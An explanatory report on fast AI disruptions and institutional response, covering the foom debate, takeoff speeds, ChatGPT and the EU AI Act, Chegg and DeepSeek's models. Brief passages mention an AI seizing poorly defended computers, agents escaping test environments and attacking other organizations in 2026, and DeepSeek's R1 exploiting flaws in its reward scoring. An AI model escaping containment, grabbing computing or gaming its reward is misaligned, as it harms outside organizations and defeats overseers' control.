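# Sudden AI disruption from unexpected actors, and how fast institutions can adapt

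## What counts as a sudden disruption from an unexpected actor

A sudden AI disruption is a change in what AI can do, how many people use it, what it costs or the harm it causes that arrives within months and forces governments or firms to revise their plans. It comes from an unexpected actor if most forecasters and officials were not watching its source, which may be a person, a firm, a country or, in some cases, an AI system acting on its own. Institutions have trouble with such changes because a legislature can spend years on a law and many firms budget a year or more ahead. A change that lasts three months may be over before either has met to discuss it.

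Most of the evidence comes from five episodes: OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the Chinese firm DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025, one programmer's OpenClaw software from November 2025, the share sell-offs of February 2026 in which a former karaoke company played a part, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in April 2026.

People draw two claims from episodes like these. The strong claim is that a small or unknown actor can transform a field within months, which means lastingly changing how people work in it or who earns the money. The weak claim is that such an actor can force others to change their plans within months. To do that, it only has to look like a threat. Rivals may cut prices, investors may sell and a ministry may draft a ban even if the product turns out to be ordinary. Evidence for the weak claim is therefore fairly easy to find, but it is not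 evidence for the strong claim.

The phrase "nobody saw it coming" causes similar trouble. Communications of the ACM's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025) applies a version of it to DeepSeek, in a passage that takes in the firm, its low costs and the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value all at once. At least four surprises can hide in such a remark:

- Who did it. An obscure firm matches a model that others already sell, so the name is new and the capability is not.
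- When it happened. Forecasters expected this capability from this laboratory, but two years later.
- What the system could do. A famous laboratory releases a model on schedule, and the model turns out to have a skill that nobody had thought to test for.
- How others reacted. Little new has appeared, but customers rush in or investors rush out.

A forecaster can be right about three of these and badly wrong about the fourth. The remedies also differ. Watching more firms would help with an obscure newcomer but not with a market panic.

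### Where the strong claim comes from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether one AI project could overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.

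Yudkowsky expected AI capability to increase quickly, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and locally, inside a single project. He later allowed that an increase over two years would support his argument just as well. In 2011 he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe a scenario in which a small team adds a few deep insights to the published science, works out of sight for a while, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

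The argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Human researchers improve their knowledge, but the design of their brains stays the same. An AI that found a better way to store its memories could adopt it and use it in the search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* compares this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, wealth grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, wealth grows exponentially, dy/dt = my. Yudkowsky doubted that a self-improving AI would follow such a smooth curve. He thought that improvements would either stop producing further improvements or accelerate out of control, with only a narrow range between the two where the pace would be comfortable for human institutions. He added that an AI could also speed up without recursion, for example by taking over poorly defended computers or renting more of them, and so gain thousands of times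 its original hardware.

Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay and compound in one place because AI systems would have difficulty trading them. Two AIs with different designs would each form their own concept of the same apple, in effect in different languages, and transferring part of one mind to the other would take more work than learning the same thing from scratch.

Hanson attacked this local part. He imagined a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the results to itself, and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described how computers could speed up the making of better computer tools, and whose team in 1968 showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team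 dispersed. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor can pull ahead of the rest. Information leaks matter a great deal, because rivals copy more when they can learn more about the leader. Shared standards also matter, because they make leaked information usable. He found the historical record encouraging. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world. He estimated that the farming revolution spread about half through farmers moving into new areas and half through neighbours copying them. He thought there was only a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, but he granted that somebody should work on the possibility.

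Later events have counted against both of them. Hanson dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he thought well of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts. Today's language models learn mostly from raw text, and a retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, counts the dispute over Cyc among the easy ones to judge. Yudkowsky looks worse on locality. AI laboratories build on closely related designs, read one another's papers and sometimes train on one another's outputs, which is very close to the trade he thought would not happen.

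The recursive engine itself is still an open matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate it with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing a given level of performance takes to train. Let C be the capability of AI systems, and Ȧ the rate at which A improves. Existing ideas affect the search for new ones directly, and they also affect it by way of better AI researchers, so progress feeds itself if

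ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

If human labour and computing power stay fixed and the sum is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises and progress fizzles. If the sum is exactly one, growth is exponential, which is Yudkowsky's keyhole. If it is above one, the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to push the sum above one. They estimate that the increase per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been growing.

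By an estimate presented as highly uncertain, the loop was not sustaining itself in September 2026, though it may before long. Even then, the beneficiary would not necessarily be small. The inequality can hold for a whole industry as easily as for one firm, and small actors tend to lack the data and the computing for experiments and training that are bottlenecks in the same model.

### Christiano's third position

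Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could change the world very quickly but disagreed about the jump. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a very intelligent machine would already transform economies and armies, and by the time the best system arrived, many others would be nearly as capable.

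In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The label is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19 percent a year, close to twice what China managed in its boom decades. At 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also criticizes the term, and describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Progress in that model is continuous, but a government that plans five years at a time would still be too slow to respond to most of it.

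Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this point in September 2021. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a retrospective on that exchange, describes the gradualist view as a continuous rise in both investment and capability. If progress follows investment, a tiny team should rarely be first. It may surprise everyone by being cheap, or by finding a use that the large laboratories had overlooked, but there should have been expensive predecessors that were nearly as good. Hanson's view allows an obscure firm to hold the best product until others copy it. Only Yudkowsky's view allows the decisive team to be one that nobody is watching, with a lead that nobody can close. The most dramatic version of the strong claim is true only if he is right, while the weak claim is compatible with all three views.

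### Leading, copying and using

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it by having it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each error. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Users access a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall copies once they are out.

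An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. A single programmer can write an agent because much of it can be ordinary software that uses somebody else's model.

Training a leading model takes far more computation than producing an answer with it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and producing text takes about two. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so one training run uses as much computation as about thirty billion answers. The developer of a leading model also pays for failed experiments and for the people who run them. Isabelle Augenstein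 of the University of Copenhagen told Communications of the ACM that the cost of such work on an academic computing budget was one reason for a growing disconnect between universities and industry.

A follower with modest funds can get surprisingly far by copying an existing model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose the follower collects a million of those thousand-token answers and trains a model of 10 billion parameters on them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations and the training another 6 × 10¹⁹, together about one part in 23,000 of the original training run. This comparison somewhat overstates the follower's advantage, because the smaller model usually starts as an open-weight model that another firm paid to train, and a distilled model often falls short of the model it copies on tasks outside the examples it learned from.

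Waiting also helps a small actor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a fall of about two and a half times each year, not counting any gains from copying. Together, these costs make a small actor much more likely to undercut the leaders than to surpass them, and undercutting them depends on someone having led first.

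### Questions to put to each case

Warning time is the period between the first public sign of a change and its main effect. At the end of their exchange, Hanson told Yudkowsky that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but was hardly unheard of. In real cases, the risk is overestimating warning time, because in hindsight almost any old paper can look like a "first sign". A sign should count only if it was public and a reasonably attentive person could have recognized it as one at the time.

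The end of the interval also needs a careful definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. These can happen years apart. The useful end point here is when firms or governments had to revise their plans.

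Response time, measured from the event to an institution's action, needs two figures because a regulator may publish a warning or a hurried ban within days and then take two years to bring an enforceable rule into force. An average would describe neither. For a firm with three months' warning and a board that reviews strategy once a year, the chance that a review falls within the warning period is one in four. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend triggers tied to observable events, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own.

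One test is whether the capability itself was ahead of trend. A cheap model from an unknown firm can look like a leap even when it fits the trend set by earlier models. At the rate of improvement just given, a tenfold saving in training would be startling after six months but ordinary after two and a half years. That rate is only a rough guide because it is based on an old and weak model, and Cunningham and colleagues name the pace of algorithmic progress inside the labs as one of the biggest unknowns.

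Another test is what remained six months or more later, in users, prices, rules or harm. Six months is enough for most panics to subside. For Claude Mythos, that much time had only just passed by October 2026. The test can miss slow successes. Six months after Engelbart demonstrated the mouse in 1968, few people outside computing had reason to think anything had changed, but by the 1990s nearly every office desk had one.

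## ChatGPT in November 2022 and the law that had to be rewritten

In November 2022 OpenAI was a seven-year-old San Francisco laboratory, well regarded among AI researchers but with very little income. *The inside story of ChatGPT*, by Fortune's AI editor (Kahn, 2023), put its staff at around 300. According to company documents Kahn saw, OpenAI projected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022, against $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other costs. Kahn gives the projected net loss as $544.5 million, which is the sum of those costs, so it may leave out the revenue. Google had more than 90 percent of the search market and earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of the same year, or roughly OpenAI's projected annual revenue every hundred minutes.

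OpenAI was small only by that comparison. Microsoft had invested $3 billion in it by then, $2 billion of that unannounced, and agreed in January 2023 to invest up to $10 billion more. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was already one of the most powerful in existence. Researchers who followed language models were certainly watching the firm, but few other people had much reason to, because they had mostly encountered AI as quiet improvements to software they already used.

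### An old model in a new package

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use free on the web. OpenAI (2022) described it as a research preview that would collect users' feedback. VentureBeat (2022) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "very much a research release" that day. OpenAI had made it by fine-tuning an existing model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had announced another model from the same series, text-davinci-003, for software developers.

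The training method was public too. A model trained only to predict the next word tends to continue the user's text instead of following the instruction in it. If someone types a question, it may add three more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, described how to correct this with further training on human data. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training. Human raters found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate, and the models followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. Customers had already been trying earlier versions through OpenAI's developer service.

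OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the chatbot produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

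The launch post compared InstructGPT and ChatGPT on a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply treated the visit as real and described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT's reply noted that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. The post also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and that slightly rewording a question could change the reply.

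The novelty in November was mostly the combination of a model that followed instructions, a chat window that let people correct it in their next message, and free access. It is hard to say how much each part contributed, but the chat window alone was probably not enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that early testers had not taken to the chatbot because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right data, and returned to the general one without much confidence. The public release brought in far more people than any test, and some of them found uses the testers had missed. Within a day, users had asked the chatbot to debug code, write a cookie recipe and do their homework.

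### How wrong OpenAI was about demand

Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with the highest guess at 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

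ChatGPT's release was a surprise almost entirely about how others reacted, the last of the four kinds of surprise that "nobody saw it coming" can describe. Specialists knew the firm, and anyone willing to pay could already use a closely related model. If the InstructGPT paper counts as the first public sign of the capability, there was more than eight months' warning. There was no comparable public sign of the demand. In the summer of 2022, a forecaster who had read every OpenAI paper could have described ChatGPT quite accurately and still have been wrong about the number of users by a factor of ten, as OpenAI's own staff were.

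The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), they used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb put January's average at about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double December's, and UBS estimated 100 million users over the month. The estimate is fairly rough, since Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reports 123 million from a UBS note of the same week. By UBS's comparison, TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, so ChatGPT would still hold the record even if the estimate were far off. OpenAI itself announced 100 million users only in November 2023, when it was counting weekly users, a stricter measure.

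Most of this growth lasted. Fox Business' *ChatGPT's wild first year* cites a report that OpenAI was taking in more than $100 million a month by October 2023, over three times its revenue for all of 2022. In August 2023, OpenAI claimed that teams in over 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company counts even if only one team uses it. But AI use also spread well beyond ChatGPT. In an international scientific assessment of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

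Competitors changed their plans within weeks. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" before the end of the year. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) describes how Microsoft was building the technology into Bing and Office by early February. ChatGPT is therefore good evidence for the strong claim that a small actor can lastingly change a field, as long as "small" can include a firm that spent over $400 million a year on computing and data and was backed by one of the world's richest companies.

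### The AI Act, date by date

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot would have had to make clear to users they were talking to a machine. But the proposal had no rules for the model underlying a chatbot, because a model that can write a recipe or rank job applicants has no single intended use.

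The Council, where national governments vote, and the European Parliament each settle their own version of an EU law before agreeing on a final text. European Sources Online dates the Council's version to 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so it can hardly have been a response. It already contained provisions on "general purpose AI", which diplomats had been discussing since late 2021. These provisions would have extended some of the high-risk duties to such systems and left the details to a later decision by the Commission. Contrary to the common story, officials in Brussels had therefore seen the gap before ChatGPT's release, but they had put off deciding how to fill it.

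ChatGPT did make the question urgent. On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted a position that added new duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on. They would have to assess risks, register their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly out of concern for young European developers such as the French firm Mistral. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on 9 December 2023 to keep binding duties and divide them into two tiers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models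 must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁴, would fall below that threshold.

The formal votes followed in March and May 2024. The EU published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024). The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the article that lets the Commission fine their providers did not. The Commission could not enforce those duties for another year, until 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but the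 EU postponed them to December 2027.

The EU took 44 months to get from ChatGPT's release to enforceable rules. Reaching a political agreement took roughly the first 12 months, legal drafting and formal votes took another 8, and the last 24 were a transition period that legislators had chosen to write into the law. More than half of the delay came after the Act was in force, so faster negotiation could have saved only part of the time. The 44-month figure applies only to new models, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

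The Commission then moved fairly quickly. It had expanded its AI Office by 38 people, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and in late August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, external testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish these summaries had already applied for a year, so the large number of companies suggests that some developers had been waiting for enforcement to start.

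The Act's first hard test concerns AI agents rather than a chatbot. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken out of their testing environments and attacked other organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in November that the Commission had sent both firms further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the firms had reported incidents, as they must, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Act's exemption for research activities may help the firms, though the same people thought the escapes could count as a failure of risk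 assessment.

The EU was somewhat lucky that the rules its legislators wrote with chatbots in mind were broad enough to cover agents, which nobody was selling in 2023. A quicker, narrower law about chatbots might have missed them. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

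### Three faster responses

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in early January 2023, about five weeks after its release, citing concerns about learning and the accuracy of its answers. The department could not block it on students' phones or home computers, and schools could ask for exemptions. In May, after a little over four months, the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban and wrote that the initial caution had overlooked the technology's potential.

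On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said the firm had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI cut off access for Italian users, then restored it on 28 April after publishing more about its use of data, giving Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check. The authority could move quickly because it was enforcing the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. Its investigation took much longer. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI contested the fine.

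China produced new binding rules within nine months. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April 2023, and the interim measures took effect on 15 August. They made providers responsible for their systems' output, and required a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. Here too the authorities could build on existing rules, which covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and they did not need a parliament to pass a law. They also softened the draft, which had required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final text required them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research that did not provide services to the public. The search company Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone about two weeks after the measures took effect, and by the end of 2024 the authorities had registered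 302 generative AI services.

The two blocks ended within months, while the conditions that Italy and China attached to continued use survived. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the reason seems to be that blocking a product gives millions of people a motive to get around the block or complain, while a condition does not inconvenience most of them. China's speed is also a poor yardstick for Europe, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The authorities there were setting terms for domestic firms that had barely started, and they had no large body of users to upset.

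### Chegg

The American company Chegg sold students a monthly subscription to worked answers and homework help, and ChatGPT offered something very similar for free. On 1 May 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had risen sharply since March and was now hurting growth in new customers. Chegg's shares fell 48 percent the next day. Investors also sold shares in other education companies. Shares in the British publisher Pearson fell about 15 percent, but had more than recovered by the end of 2024.

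Chegg's did not, but ChatGPT explains less of its decline than the fall in May might suggest. The shares had peaked above $110 in early 2021, when the pandemic kept students at home, and were already down to about $18 on the day of the warning. Subscriber numbers were also down 5 percent on the year in the first quarter of 2023, and most of that quarter came before the rise in student interest that Rosensweig described.

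ChatGPT may not be the only cause of Chegg's decline. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the usual links, to users across the United States. Chegg depended on those links, because many students found it by typing a homework question into Google. Comparing the same quarter each year removes the effect of the school calendar. Chegg had 4.8 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2023, 4.4 million a year later and 2.6 million the year after that. It lost about 9 percent of its subscribers in the first year, when ChatGPT was available throughout but AI Overviews arrived only near the end, and about 40 percent in the second. Chegg also reported that visits from non-subscribers were down 49 percent in January 2025, compared with a fall of 8 percent in the quarter when AI Overviews arrived. It sued Google in February 2025.

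The timing suggests that Google was a large part of the cause, though Chegg had an interest in blaming Google, and the figures are not enough to confirm it. Chatbots also became much better at mathematics during that second year, and students had more of them to choose from. ChatGPT may also have contributed indirectly by pushing Google to put AI answers into search sooner. A reasonable reading is that ChatGPT alone was a serious but survivable problem for Chegg in its first eighteen months, and that Chegg collapsed when students could get answers on the search page itself.

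Chegg cut 22 percent of its staff in May 2025 and another 45 percent in October, blaming the second cut on AI and the loss of traffic from Google. By the start of 2026, its share price was around a dollar and it had shifted its focus to language courses and job training.

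## DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer that used AI to make trading decisions. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the company back to 2021, when High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for training AI models, before the United States restricted their export to China. High-Flyer split DeepSeek off in May 2023 and paid for it alone, because outside investors could not see how it would make money.

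### The signs before the shock

In May 2024 DeepSeek released a language model called V2 at a very low price. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Liang later said this set off a price war with much larger Chinese firms. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set a price of 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens. Alibaba's cloud business then cut the price of one model by 97 percent, from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free (KrASIA, *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*). Tencent and iFlytek joined in on 22 May (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). Readers of English could follow this too, since Lim's *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up* (2024) covered the price cuts for Fortune the same day.

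On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek let the public try a preview of R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and said it would release R1's weights openly.

In late December DeepSeek released V3, a more conventional model, with open weights and a long paper. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so an attentive reader could tell that work on R1 was well advanced.

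DeepSeek released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, again with open weights. Within days its chatbot app was the most popular free app on Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent and the company lost $589 billion in market value, which Nusca (2025) calls the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, and Broadcom, Oracle and Arm each lost more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that technology firms would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so few. Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

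By the time of the crash, the cost figure that alarmed investors had been public for a month, the V2 price war had started eight months earlier, and R1 had been available for a week. R1 and the app's popularity were new in January, but neither was much evidence of how many chips the world would need. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* the week after the release that he suspected the app caught on partly because it showed users the model's chain of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. He added that people should have taken notice of V3 instead.

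### Why the model was cheap to train

In a conventional language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which splits much of the model into smaller networks called experts and uses only some of them at a time. For each token, the model calculates a score for every expert, picks the K experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. Leaving aside a shared part that always runs, a layer that receives the internal representation u of a token produces

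u + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u),

where Eᵢ is the i-th expert and the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert outside the top K.

Such models are awkward to train because the scoring step may keep choosing the same few experts, so the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided this by adding a small adjustable number to each expert's score, which it used only to choose experts. After every training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

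V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. A conventional model of the same size would have needed eighteen times as many, though it would probably also have been somewhat better. V3's total is about a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for its stricter tier. The extra training for R1, the model that caused the most alarm in early 2025, was far too small to bring the total up to the threshold. The Act's main numerical test would therefore have missed R1, although the Commission can also put a model in the upper tier on other grounds.

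DeepSeek also saved money by using less precise arithmetic. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which halves the memory per number and speeds up the calculation, but allows only 256 different values. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek kept higher precision where errors would do the most damage. DeepSeek said it was the first to demonstrate this method on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues say leading American laboratories had already been training in 8 bits for some time, so this may only have been the first published demonstration.

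DeepSeek made some of the savings in response to US export controls. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2022 controls. These chips calculate as fast as the restricted H100 but exchange data with one another more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could send data while calculating, which hid most of the delay.

R1 started from V3's base model and added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on problems whose answers a simple program could check, such as mathematics problems with known results and code that had to pass tests. ChatGPT's training, by contrast, had depended on human rankings of answers.

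For each question, the model produced a group of 16 answers. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, nobody learns anything from the question. The usual alternative needs another model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. Comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary.

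The first result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. During training, its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand readable examples and later added other kinds of training. Tasks such as writing have no answer key, so DeepSeek still used a model to score the answers. It kept that stage short because R1 began to exploit flaws in the scoring.

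### R1 beside o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | School and competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2% | 48.9% |
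| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so R1's lead there was about a fifth of one problem. o1 was clearly better at factual questions and at editing code. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's own scores for o1, and the testing conditions may have differed. o1 is ahead on four of the seven rows above, although Patel and colleagues complain that DeepSeek left out tests on which R1 did not lead. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, provided an independent check. On 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in its ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

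Google offered a cheap alternative to o1 before DeepSeek did. Patel and colleagues point out that, a month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the three tests Google reported. That release caused no panic. OpenAI had also already announced results for o3, a much stronger successor to o1.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. The technical report lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3's main training, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final adjustments. The total is 2.788 million, equivalent to 2,048 chips running for about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is $5.576 million.

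DeepSeek did not rent the chips, so the $2 hourly rate is an accounting assumption. At $3 an hour the total would be $8.4 million, still a small sum for a model of this quality. The omissions matter much more than the hourly rate. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data collection and hardware purchases. Amodei values 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $41 million.

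R1's additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate. The first version of the R1 paper gave no figure, and Patel and colleagues suspected DeepSeek of hiding a large amount of computation. The later figure suggests that at least the final runs were cheap, though it too leaves out much of the earlier experimentation.

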